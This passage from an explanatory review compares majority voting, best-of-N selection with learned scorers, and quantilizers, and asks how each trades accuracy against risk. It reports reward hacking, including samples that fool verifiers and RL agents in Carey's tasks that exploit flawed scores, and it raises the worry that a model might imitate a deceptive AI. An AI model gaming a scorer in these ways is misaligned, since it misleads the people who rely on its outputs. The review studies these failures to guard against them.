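| More reasoning, same model | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
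| Programs, same model | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| More accurate helper | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Less accurate helper | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

More reasoning from the same model almost never changed the vote, as one would expect of further draws from the same distribution. When the vote was wrong, eight new solutions gave the same wrong answer at least five times in 31% of cases, and in another 60% no answer reached five. They overrode the vote in only 4.5%.

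Programs did better. When at least five had to agree, they produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases. Requiring six removed all observed regressions and only reduced rescues to 2.59. Programs also confirmed a wrong vote less often, in 11% of cases instead of 31%. A program can search thousands of possibilities that a written solution has to handle by argument, so it may well make different errors.

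A separate test suggests that running the code matters. When gpt-oss-20b had to predict the output of its programs, it overrode no votes. Running the same programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, though the overrides came from only five questions. A program can still solve the wrong problem without raising an error, so a successful run doesn't show that the answer is correct.

The more accurate helpers produced the most rescues, 9.04 per 100 cases at the loosest setting, with about 0.4 regressions. But anyone who has a more accurate model could use it alone. Adding Qwen3-30B as a helper raised the accuracy of R1-8B's vote from 69.6% to 83.6%, but a plain vote over the helper's own eight solutions scored 84.0%, so the weaker model's 16 samples added no accuracy. The most promising pair was gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3-30B as its helper, which scored 1.8 points above Qwen3-30B's vote over 16 samples,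 with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +4.4.

Requiring more agreement made overrides rarer but not reliably better. With more accurate helpers, 84% of overrides were rescues when seven of eight solutions agreed, and 54% when all eight did. The second figure is based on only five questions, too few to show that requiring unanimity is worse. A strict rule probably causes few regressions mainly because it seldom overrides an answer.

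### Asking a judge, or reading the debate

Another way to overrule a vote is to have an additional model read the arguments. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three assistant models from different companies (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) debate 1,754 questions for two rounds and then vote. The models split two to one on 686 questions, and the outvoted model was right on 175 of these, about a quarter.

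GPT-4o judged the full debates and recovered 70 of the 175, but it also made 94 changes that the researchers counted as harmful. By their count, accuracy ended up 1.4 points lower than with no intervention. They attribute this to blind spots that the judge shares with the debaters. A small statistical classifier overturned only 48 votes, 39 of them correctly, for a gain of 1.7 points. It used features of the debate such as how often the models endorsed each other's arguments and whether the dissenter kept to its position.

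Both results are probably somewhat overstated. He and colleagues count the majority as right whenever the dissenter is wrong, but both can be wrong on questions with several possible answers, so some of the judge's 94 changes counted as harmful may have been harmless. They also chose the classifier's cut-off for each benchmark using the same predictions they then scored. With one cut-off for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.1 points.

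When Ma and Zhang used a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, to choose among the five most common answers from R1-8B, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on their test questions but fell by 1.1 points on their development questions.

### Parallel sampling in current frontier systems

OpenAI and Google both sell settings that use more computation on a single question, but they describe publicly only in outline how these work. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models have a standard mode and a pro mode. Pro mode does "more model work", and OpenAI charges for the extra tokens at the usual rate. It is independent of the reasoning effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* adds that pro mode returns a single final answer, and that users don't need to ask for several candidate answers. In ChatGPT, GPT-6 Pro runs on GPT-6 Astra.

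This would fit a system that draws several solutions at once and reduces them to one. OpenAI described the pro setting of the earlier GPT-5 as using parallel computation when answering. But in its descriptions of the current mode, OpenAI does not specify how many solutions the system draws, if it draws several, or whether it votes on, ranks or merges them. OpenAI also offers a multi-agent mode, in which one model coordinates several others working in parallel and combines their results. That mode suits tasks that divide into separate parts, so it is closer to dividing up work than to making repeated attempts at one question.

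Google has been slightly more specific about Deep Think, the corresponding mode of its Gemini models. According to the company's August 2025 text, reproduced in Trade The News' *Launches Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to Ultra subscribers* (2025), Gemini generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them before it answers. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) likewise describes parallel reasoning that explores several hypotheses at once. A system that combines ideas can reach an answer that none of its first attempts contained, which neither voting nor best-of-N can do. The experiments on plain voting may therefore be a poor guide to how Deep Think fails.

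The Decoder reports a benchmark from an OpenAI paper in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed 28.7% of multi-step analyses correctly in its standard form and 31.5% in its pro form, which uses more computation. OpenAI has not disclosed the pro form's method, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of this modest gain comes from selecting among samples.

On some older tests, the strongest models make so few errors that voting can improve their scores only slightly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, where small models' most common answer was wrong on more than 60% of the questions. When a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, at least half of its samples for that question are wrong. With an average error rate of 4%, Astra's most common answer can therefore be wrong on at most 8% of the questions.

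OpenAI also reports coverage on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had been equally likely to solve every task, it would have solved 96% within four attempts, so most of its failures must have been on tasks that it fails nearly every time.

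## Best-of-N with a learned scorer

Most questions have no checker, so best-of-N needs a learned scorer. For example, no program can test whether an explanation of inflation is clear, and someone who asks for help with a sum usually doesn't have the correct answer. With a perfect checker, extra samples can only help, but a learned scorer makes mistakes, so each extra sample is another chance to draw an output it overrates.

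### WebGPT

OpenAI's WebGPT is an unusually clear example because its underlying model was trained to imitate people. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) recorded about 6,000 sessions in which people looked up a question in a text-based web browser and wrote an answer with references. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict each person's next action, from their search queries to the wording of their answers.

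The scorer learned from about 16,000 comparisons in which people judged two model-written answers to the same question. If one answer scores s points higher than another, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), or about 73% for a one-point lead. For each test question, the 175-billion-parameter imitation model browsed and answered 64 separate times, and the system returned the highest-scoring answer.

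Human judges preferred these answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The first comparison is more informative because many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort replies.

Judges also preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the imitator 68% of the time. When Nakano and colleagues trained the imitator by reinforcement learning against the same scorer, judges preferred the result to the plain imitator only 58% of the time. If preferences follow the formula above, judges would prefer the best of 64 to the reinforcement-learned version about 61% of the time, and the demonstrators' answers to a single answer from the imitator about 63% of the time. Selection would then have moved the model from somewhat worse than its demonstrators to slightly better.

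Selection may have done better than reinforcement learning partly because, with 64 attempts, the system could visit many more websites and judge what it found with hindsight. The scorer had also learned mainly from answers by the imitator and by best-of-N, so it may have been less reliable on the unfamiliar answers that reinforcement learning produced. Combining the two methods added little to selection alone.

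WebGPT still repeated some popular myths. On TruthfulQA, its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, well above GPT-3. Asked about smashing a mirror, it avoided GPT-3's superstition and said that you might cut yourself. But asked whether a wish will succeed if you dream of doing something, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues picked these two examples to show a success and a failure, and they note that WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources. The human judges had looked mostly at whether the references supported an answer, so an answer citing a page that promotes a myth could well score highly.

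### Solutions that fool the verifier

A scorer's mistakes are easier to see in mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) created GSM8K and set the record of 55% that PaLM later beat with majority voting. Their method has four steps.

1. Fine-tune GPT-3 for two passes over 7,500 problems with solutions written by people.
2. Draw 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one right or wrong by its final answer.
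3. Train a second model, the verifier, to predict from a problem and a solution whether the solution is right.
4. For each test problem, draw 100 solutions and return the one that the verifier ranks highest.

They stopped the first step early because further training made the samples more alike and sharply reduced coverage at 100 attempts, even though it kept improving the model's single best guess.

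With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one, but the verifier did not help when there were few training problems.

The smaller model's accuracy rose with the number of solutions sampled per problem up to about 400, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". They did not isolate such solutions, but other results suggest the verifier was fairly crude. A large model with a small verifier did much better than a small model with a large verifier, which they take as a sign that verifiers often rely on coarse cues. Some of the training labels were also misleading, because a solution with faulty reasoning counted as right if it reached the right number.

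In one example, Jeff and Brad divide $100 and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The solution that the smaller verifier ranked first out of 100 gives Jeff $400.

Taking a vote among the verifier's top-ranked solutions improved the results. A wrong solution that scores highly through some quirk may have few others near the top that share its answer, whereas correct solutions all agree. With 100 solutions, it was best to count only the top three to five (3–5%), and with 3,200, roughly the top 30 (about 1%). With more samples, a larger share could therefore be discarded before the vote.

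### How far selection moves the imitator

To compare best-of-N with other methods, researchers need to measure how much selection changes the model's behaviour. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the outputs that best-of-N returns, of the logarithm of the output's probability under best-of-N divided by its probability under the original model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

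A short calculation gives the usual formula. Rank every possible output by its score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so that a rank of 0.9 means that the output beats 90% of what the model produces. The rank of one random sample is then uniform between 0 and 1. The best of N samples ranks below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so its rank has density N u^(N−1). The original density is 1 everywhere, so the divergence is the average of log N + (N − 1) log u over the selected outputs. The average of log u is −1/N, which gives

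distance = log N − (N − 1)/N

| Samples N | Distance (nats) | Highest possible win rate over one sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | above 99.99% |

The distance grows only with the logarithm of N, so best-of-N needs many samples to move a model far. In a post on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples per question to reach that distance.

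The formula assumes that the model never produces the same output twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that in general it is only an upper bound, and that it can be far too high. Suppose a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, and the score favours the first. Best-of-64 returns the first almost every time, which doubles its probability, so the true distance is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats, and its value keeps growing with N, while the true distance never exceeds 0.69.

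Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is accurate when N² times the probability of the likeliest output is far below 1. Long texts usually meet this condition, but one-letter answers to multiple-choice questions do not.

The last column of the table comes from the same paper. If the best-of-N output is compared with one more sample from the original model, there are N + 1 samples in all, each equally likely to have the highest score. The selected output therefore scores higher than the extra sample at most N/(N + 1) of the time. For WebGPT that limit is 98.5%, but people preferred the selected answer only 68% of the time. Some of the gap is unavoidable because people disagree about close cases, but scorer error could account for much of it.

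Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted a curve to the rise and fall of true quality. They let one large scorer, the "gold" model, stand in for human judgement and trained smaller scorers on its verdicts. They could then calculate the "true" quality of every selected output without asking people. With d as the square root of the distance in nats, the gain in gold score under best-of-N closely followed

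gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the scorer. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that value. If the peak came at 4 nats, for example, best-of-N would reach it with about 150 samples, but the gain would not vanish until 16 nats, or roughly 24 million samples. On a curve like this, moderate best-of-N is fairly safe because it moves so slowly. The curve is a fit to averages from models of 2022, though, and a poor scorer can do harm much sooner.

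### Why more samples can make things worse

Even a very accurate scorer can fail when N is large. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its samples, and the scorer ranks every correct sample above every wrong one, except that one sample in 1,000 is wrong but gets the highest score. Best-of-N succeeds if it draws at least one correct sample and none of these high-scoring wrong samples, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.599^N.

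| Samples N | Best-of-N is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% |
| 5 | 91.8% |
| 12 | 98.6% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | below 0.01% |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general bound. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error over the model's ordinary samples. Let C measure how rare good outputs are. If good outputs are simply the correct ones, C is one over the model's chance of producing one, here 2.5. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall in true quality compared with an ideal choice is at most

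C/N + √(N ε²)

The first term falls with N because the samples become more likely to include a good output. The second grows because any output, including one with a large error, can be up to N times as common among selected samples as among ordinary ones. The mean squared error can therefore rise from ε² to Nε², and the average size of an error is at most the square root of that. In the example, ε² is 0.001, so the second term reaches 1, the largest possible shortfall, at N = 1,000.

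In the worst case, the loss does grow this fast. Huang and colleagues also prove that even with the best choice of N, the shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves order ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. When answers are either right or wrong, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal.

Inference-time pessimism, an alternative to best-of-N, draws an output at random, weighted by how far its score exceeds a cut-off. Outputs below the cut-off get no weight. Scores have a maximum, so the weights do too, and the method can raise an output's probability by at most a fixed factor, however many samples it draws.

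The experiments used Phi-3-mini, an instruction-tuned model, with four scorers of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. Each cell gives the percentage increase in accuracy over ordinary samples, first for best-of-8,192 and then for the pessimistic method.

| Scorer | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion | −5.6, +0.9 | −5.6, −0.7 | +3.3, +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1, +5.6 | +7.6, +14.3 | +15.4, +18.4 |
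| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1, +12.0 | +25.4, +24.5 | +41.7, +41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1, +12.4 | +16.2, +21.1 | +21.7, +26.7 |

With the weakest scorer, choosing the best of 8,192 solutions to a grade-school problem was worse than picking one at random. With the two largest scorers, best-of-N still gave large gains with that many samples, so the choice of scorer mattered far more than the choice of method. Many of the differences between the methods are within the margin of error (about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 on the other two benchmarks). The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues tuned its cut-off parameter but fixed N for best-of-N at a very high value.

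### Rises, falls and turning points

Selecting outputs that score well without being good is a form of reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) defines it for any selection method with a setting, such as N, that raises both the average score and the distance from the original model. Hacking occurs if true quality is lower at every setting beyond some threshold than at the threshold, even though the score keeps rising. The paper compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring of many samples is usually one that the scorer overrates.

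Their main theorem is that true quality has at most one turning point as N grows. It therefore rises throughout, falls throughout, falls and then rises, or rises and then falls, which is the only case that counts as hacking.

The theorem is stated too broadly, because it covers any bounded measure of quality. Suppose a model's outputs are ranked from lowest to highest score, and the bottom 50% are wrong, the next 49% right, the next 0.99% wrong and the top 0.01% right. Best-of-N accuracy is then 49% at N = 1, 93% at N = 6, 6% at N = 500 and 99% at N = 50,000, so it has two turning points. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-N if quality rises with the score up to some point and then falls, which may well be the usual pattern.

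A single peak would make the best N easy to find, but the search still requires some outputs whose true quality is known, for example from a stronger and more expensive judge. Khalaf and colleagues also tested a softer rule that draws N samples and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). The score has almost no effect when λ is small, and a large λ gives ordinary best-of-N.

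In a more realistic test, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, fine-tuned on example replies but not on human preferences, generated 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. A large scorer stood in for true quality, as in the work of Gao and colleagues, and scorers with only 44 million parameters learned from its preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the labels flipped. With some of the small scorers, true quality rose and then fell as selection became stronger, and tuning λ or N avoided the fall. With others, any selection made the outputs worse, and the best policy was to ignore the score because it held no useful signal to recover.

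### Judging by win rate

Block, who worked on the analysis of best-of-N's worst cases, has since partly defended the method. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that average quality is often the wrong measure. Many scorers learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, so the data show which answer is better but not by how much. Multiplying all the scores by ten greatly changes the squared error without changing which answer best-of-N picks.

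Success is measured here by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the selected output beats an ordinary sample. The scorer's error, e, is roughly the share of random pairs that it puts in the wrong order. The shortfall in win rate is at most about N × e × log(1/e), plus a term that shrinks as N grows. With the best choice of N, the worst-case shortfall is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest that any method using the same samples and scores can achieve.

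The two papers are compatible. The worst cases for average quality depend on rare outputs of extreme quality, which hardly affect a win rate because it counts every loss the same, however large. Win rate suits a chatbot whose replies vary moderately in quality, but it is a poor measure where one very bad output matters more than many slightly better ones.

Best-of-N still suffers from hacking under this measure if N is too large. Sriraman and Block prevent this by drawing N samples and returning a random one from the top 1/M by score. In the example with one overrated sample in 1,000, setting M = 10 and N = 1,000 means picking at random among the top 100. On average, one of these is overrated and the other 99 are correct, so the method is right 99% of the time, compared with 37% for best-of-1,000. Drawing more samples leaves this figure at 99%.

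However, users must now tune M instead of N. A cautious choice of M also lowers quality somewhat when the scorer is good, because the method treats everything in the top group as equal. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain more common where people can tune N.

The right amount of caution may also differ between questions. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) relate it to how scores cluster near the maximum. With scores from 0 to 1, they model the share of samples within u of the top score as u^(1/κ), where κ varies by question. If κ is 0.5, only one sample in 10,000 scores above 0.99, and their analysis favours ordinary best-of-N because a cautious rule would rarely pick these samples. If κ is 2, a tenth of samples score that high. Choosing the highest then gains little in score and may mostly select for the scorer's errors, so their analysis favours caution. Their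 method estimates κ from the samples and adjusts the selection rule for each question. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

### Combining votes and scores

A vote ignores everything except how often an answer appears, and best-of-N ignores exactly that. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, use the frequency first and the score second:

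1. Draw N samples and group them by final answer.
2. Discard every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold.
3. Return the remaining answer with the highest score.

The first filter works because a scorer that is accurate on average can't be badly wrong about a common answer. If an answer makes up a share q of the model's samples and the scorer misjudges it by Δ, that answer alone adds qΔ² to the mean squared error. So Δ is at most ε/√q, where ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error. With ε = 0.1, the scorer can misjudge an answer with 25% of the samples by at most 0.2, but an answer with 1% by as much as 1.

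The scorer can then select a correct answer that isn't the most common one. Suppose 30% of the samples give the correct answer, 40% give the same wrong answer, and the rest are scattered across many other answers. With many samples, majority voting always picks the wrong answer. If answers with less than 10% of the samples are removed first, only the top two remain, and the scorer only has to rank the correct one higher.

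Weighting each vote by its score is a weaker remedy. Di and colleagues prove that for any fixed weighting, there are questions where a rare correct answer still loses to a common wrong one, even if the scorer makes no errors.

A test of the method used Qwen3-4B-Instruct to generate 500 samples for each MATH-500 problem and a 7-billion-parameter mathematics scorer to rate them. Each answer's score was the average score of the samples that reached it.

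| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N (no threshold) | 83.6% |
| Threshold 0.3% | 86.0% |
| Threshold 0.5% | 86.8% |
| Threshold 0.7% | 86.6% |
| Threshold 1.1% | 86.6% |
| Threshold 1.5% | 87.4% |
| Majority vote | 86.4% |

With 500 samples, a threshold of 0.3% discards only the answers that appeared once, and this alone recovered 12 problems. Most of the harm to best-of-N therefore came from one-off answers that happened to score highly, which fits the explanation Cobbe and colleagues gave in 2021. The gain over majority voting is much less certain, because it was five problems at the best of five thresholds, and majority voting did slightly better at the lowest threshold.

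On the harder AIME 2024 problems, best-of-N accuracy tended to fall as the number of samples grew from 100 to 2,000, while majority voting stayed level at a lower accuracy. With 200 or more samples, the combined method beat both. A scorer can help more on problems like these because the correct answer is more often in the minority.

The filter discards the correct answer if that answer's share of the samples is below the threshold, and nobody knows that share in advance. The method also fails if the scorer rates a popular wrong answer above the correct one. This risk depends on what the scorer was trained on. The GSM8K verifiers were trained using an answer key, which can mark a common mistake as wrong however many people make it. WebGPT's scorer was trained on human preferences, so it could inherit a misconception that the judges shared with the demonstrators.

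## Selecting from human-like samples as a safety measure

Sriraman and Block pick at random from the top-scoring fraction of the samples so that a flawed score does less damage to quality. AI safety researchers had proposed nearly the same rule a decade earlier as a safety measure. A system that searches for the highest-scoring plan may find one that nobody foresaw or wants. A system that imitates people is unlikely to do that, but it is not much more capable than they are. Mild selection among human-like plans might add some ability while keeping most of the safety of imitation.

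### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, made the proposal in *Quantilizers*, a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer for this task would choose at random among the more profitable actions a human trader might take.

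A quantilizer uses a base distribution D, which gives the probability that a person would take each action, a score U and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by U and selects from the top until their probabilities under D add up to q. It then samples from this group in proportion to D. At q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q tends to 0 it becomes an optimizer restricted to actions that have some probability under D.

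Because the group's probabilities add up to q, dividing each by q makes them add up to 1. Every action in the group therefore has probability D(a)/q under the quantilizer. If the last action straddles the boundary, only part of its probability counts and it gets less than that. Everything below the boundary gets zero. So for every action a,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the expected harm from action a, which is never negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is

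Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

A 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times the expected harm of imitation, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. This is true even if the score ranks the most harmful actions highest.

No rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher average score than a quantilizer. If a rule gave some action a probability above D(a)/q, the guarantee would fail in the case where all the harm came from that action. The probability of each action a can therefore be at most D(a)/q. Under these caps, filling the highest-scoring actions to their caps first maximizes the average score, and this is how a quantilizer assigns probability.

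The cap also addresses an old worry that a system aiming only for a good enough result might get it by building an optimizer. MIRI points out that a quantilizer would seldom do this if building an optimizer is very unlikely under the base distribution.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, describes the approach as appealing because nobody has to trust any individual action, but objects that its parameters are hard to set. If imitation has expected harm c and the acceptable level is r, then q, the top fraction of samples to choose from, must be at least c/r, and nobody knows c for a powerful system.

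### A cap on any choice among N samples

Majority voting and best-of-N have a similar cap. Suppose each sample has a certain fault with probability p. A rule that returns one of N independent samples can return the fault only if at least one sample has it, so

P(the rule returns the fault) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np

The last step holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The bound applies to selection by votes, learned scorers and judges, even if a scorer always prefers faulty outputs. It also applies to whole classes of outputs, so it is no weaker when a harmful plan can be worded in a thousand ways.

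Best-of-N has roughly the same cap on the probability of returning a faulty sample as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. If the rule instead picks at random from the top 1/M of N samples, the cap does not grow with N. Each sample is faulty with probability p, and the rule returns any given sample with probability at most M/N, so the probability of returning a faulty one is at most N × p × M/N = Mp.

For the same cap, the output of a 0.1-quantilizer scores higher than an ordinary sample 95% of the time, compared with 90.9% for best-of-10. But *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-N gives essentially the best possible win rate for a given Kullback–Leibler distance from the model. Best-of-19 also wins 95% of the time, at a distance of 2.00 nats, compared with 2.30 for the quantilizer.

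Kullback–Leibler distance averages the departure from the base model over all outputs, while the cap limits how much any single output's probability can rise. The cap is the relevant measure for a rare disaster, which best-of-19 can make up to 19 times as likely, compared with up to 10 times for the quantilizer.

### Rare faults and common faults

The same cap applies to every selection rule, but the rules can behave very differently below it. Suppose a model chooses between two actions, one of which is faulty, and a system draws 25 samples.

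| How the system chooses | Fault in 1% of samples | Fault in 60% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 1% | 60% |
| Best-of-25, scorer prefers the fault | 22% | above 99.99% |
| 0.1-quantilizer, scorer prefers the fault | 10% | 100% |
| Majority vote over 25 | about 5 in 10^20 | 85% |
| Best-of-25, scorer prefers the other action | 1 in 10^50 | about 3 in a million |

The rare fault wins the vote only if it appears in at least 13 of the 25 samples. There are about 5.2 million ways to choose 13 samples, and the probability that the fault appears in any given 13 is around 10^−26, so its chance of winning is around 5 × 10^−20. The common fault usually appears in at least 13 samples, so it usually wins.

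Majority voting thus filters out rare disasters but makes common faults more frequent. Because it doesn't use a scorer, it is much safer than best-of-N when the scorer might rate a terrible action highest. However, it suppresses rare insights as thoroughly as rare disasters. If 1% of samples contain a brilliant idea, majority voting will never return it, whereas best-of-25 with a good scorer will find it 22% of the time.

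The 1% has to be the chance that any one sample shows the fault on a given question. If a model instead fails in every sample on 1% of questions, as with the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues counted, voting does not lower the failure rate.

Voting protects against a rare fault only if the harmless samples also agree with one another. Suppose the fault always takes the same form and has probability 1%, while the other 99% is spread evenly over a thousand harmless answers. The fault is then the most common answer, and a vote over enough samples returns it. A plain vote therefore offers little protection for open-ended plans, which rarely match exactly.

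*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) avoids the matching problem by comparing the probabilities that several models give to an output. Its algorithm either returns an output or abstains, and its risk is competitive with that of the safest models in the group. Taking the median probability for each output illustrates the intuition. If one of three models gives a harmful text probability 0.3 and the others give it zero, an equal mixture gives it 0.1, but the median is zero. The method needs the safe models to have some likely outputs in common, and it can't remove a fault that the models share, since the median is 0.6 if all three give a harmful text probability 0.6.

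### When to imitate, quantilize or optimize

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks which strategy has the best guarantee when the score leaves something out. An action's true value is U(a) + I(a), where U is the score and I is an unknown term for everything the designer failed to write down. The only thing known about I is that its average over human demonstrations is at least −k. This assumes that people demonstrating the task rarely break the rules a designer may forget to state.

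Which strategy is best depends on the values that I can take. In the table, c is a positive constant.

| Possible values of I | Best strategy | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or below, with no lower limit | Quantilization | Average U in the top group − k/q |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Optimization or imitation | Highest U − c, or average human U − k |
| Anything | Imitation | Average human U − k |

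In the first row, the score may overrate an action by any amount but never underrates one. The result extends to scores that underrate actions by a limited amount, but the guarantee is weaker. Suppose the scores of human actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and k is 0.005. The top group has an average score of 1 − q/2, and the guarantee is 1 − q/2 − k/q. The guarantee is 0.495 for plain imitation (q = 1), rises to 0.90 at q = 0.1, then falls to 0.495 at q = 0.01 and −4.0 at q = 0.001. The best q here is √(2k), so selection should be milder when the demonstrations contain more hidden harm, and plain imitation is best when k is 0.5 or more.

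Quantilization loses its advantage once an action can be much better than its score. Benefits that the score misses in low-scoring actions may have been offsetting harms that it misses in high-scoring ones, and a quantilizer loses those benefits when it discards the low-scoring actions. If the possible harms are bounded, an optimizer at least gets the highest score in exchange for the risk. If the harms are unbounded, only imitation has any guarantee.

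Carey then tested the idea in three simulated tasks with deliberately bad scores. In Mountain Car, the score rewarded a car for being far to the right, though the goal was to reach the finish quickly. In Hopper, it rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, though the goal was to keep moving without falling. Video Pinball used the ordinary game score, which players can inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. For the quantilizers, Carey trained networks to imitate only the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations.

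Reinforcement learning agents trained on the flawed scores exploited them in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the Hopper robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents on the true objective in every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only at q = 0.01. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore overstated.

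The theory also failed to predict where quantilization would work. The guarantee requires that the hidden term can never be positive, which was true only of Video Pinball and not of Hopper. One possible reason is a shortage of data. Keeping the top 1% leaves about 38 of Hopper's 3,835 demonstrations to learn from, but only nine of Mountain Car's 901 and about four of Video Pinball's 380.

Random selection from high-reward options gives a more favourable result in a simpler setting. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent moves at random until it has visited every state, then picks a random state from those with an observed reward above a threshold and stays there. When only a small fraction of states have a falsely high observed reward, the agent's average loss is close to zero. The base distribution here is the list of states, so the result depends on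 false rewards being rare and not on human caution.

### Language models as the base distribution

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The selection step is now easy to build, since anyone with a language model and a scorer can draw a hundred samples and pick one of the top ten at random. It is much harder to find a base distribution safe enough for the quantilizer's guarantee to be useful.

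Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers a model trained on human text and prompted to describe how a good person would carry out some task. A single sample would be about as safe and capable as a person. But the prompt also fits people who merely think of themselves as good. Human text also contains plenty of fiction, so the probability that a model writes about an act differs from the probability that a person would commit it.

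Kang and colleagues found that assistant models match human text less well, so later training adds another gap. The cap still holds relative to the assistant's distribution, but no longer relative to what people would do.

Prompting is also a form of selection. In a forum post, Carey argues that a prompted language model can be seen as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would write that prompt. Keeping only the human text that begins with the prompt can make a continuation up to 1/q times as common as it is in all human text. For a prompt of 20 tokens with probability 0.1 each, that factor is 10^20, which makes the guarantee relative to all human text practically useless, though the prompted model might still be safe for other reasons.

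Jermyn mainly objects that a quantilizer can't become more powerful without becoming more dangerous. A small q favours plans by unusually capable people, who can do more damage, including by accident. It also favours rarer outputs, in which the model may be imitating something that isn't human, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. If only one plan in a million would solve a hard scientific problem, q has to be about 10^−6. A disastrous plan that scores well and has probability 10^−7 could then make up a tenth of what the quantilizer returns.

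One commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than optimizers when the base distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering, not to make generative models safer. That is a fair reading of the theorem, but it implies that the method offers little for tasks far beyond human ability. The commenter also thought the statistical trade-off mattered less than the risk that the base distribution was unsafe.

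The compute required is another problem, because making selection ten times stricter takes ten times as many samples. Jermyn doubts that this can compete with training a larger model for longer. The commenter suggested training a new model on the selected outputs, much as Huang and colleagues did, so that the extra compute is used during training instead of each time the model is run.

Another commenter said that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden harm has no upper limit. Strictly, the guarantee needs only the average harm under the base distribution to be finite. In practice, a very rare and very large harm can dominate that average without appearing in a test. If a million samples contain no disaster, the true rate could still be about 3 in a million (the 95% upper confidence limit), and best-of-1,000 could raise that to about 0.3%. Jermyn agreed with the comment and doubted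 that useful bounds on the harm exist.

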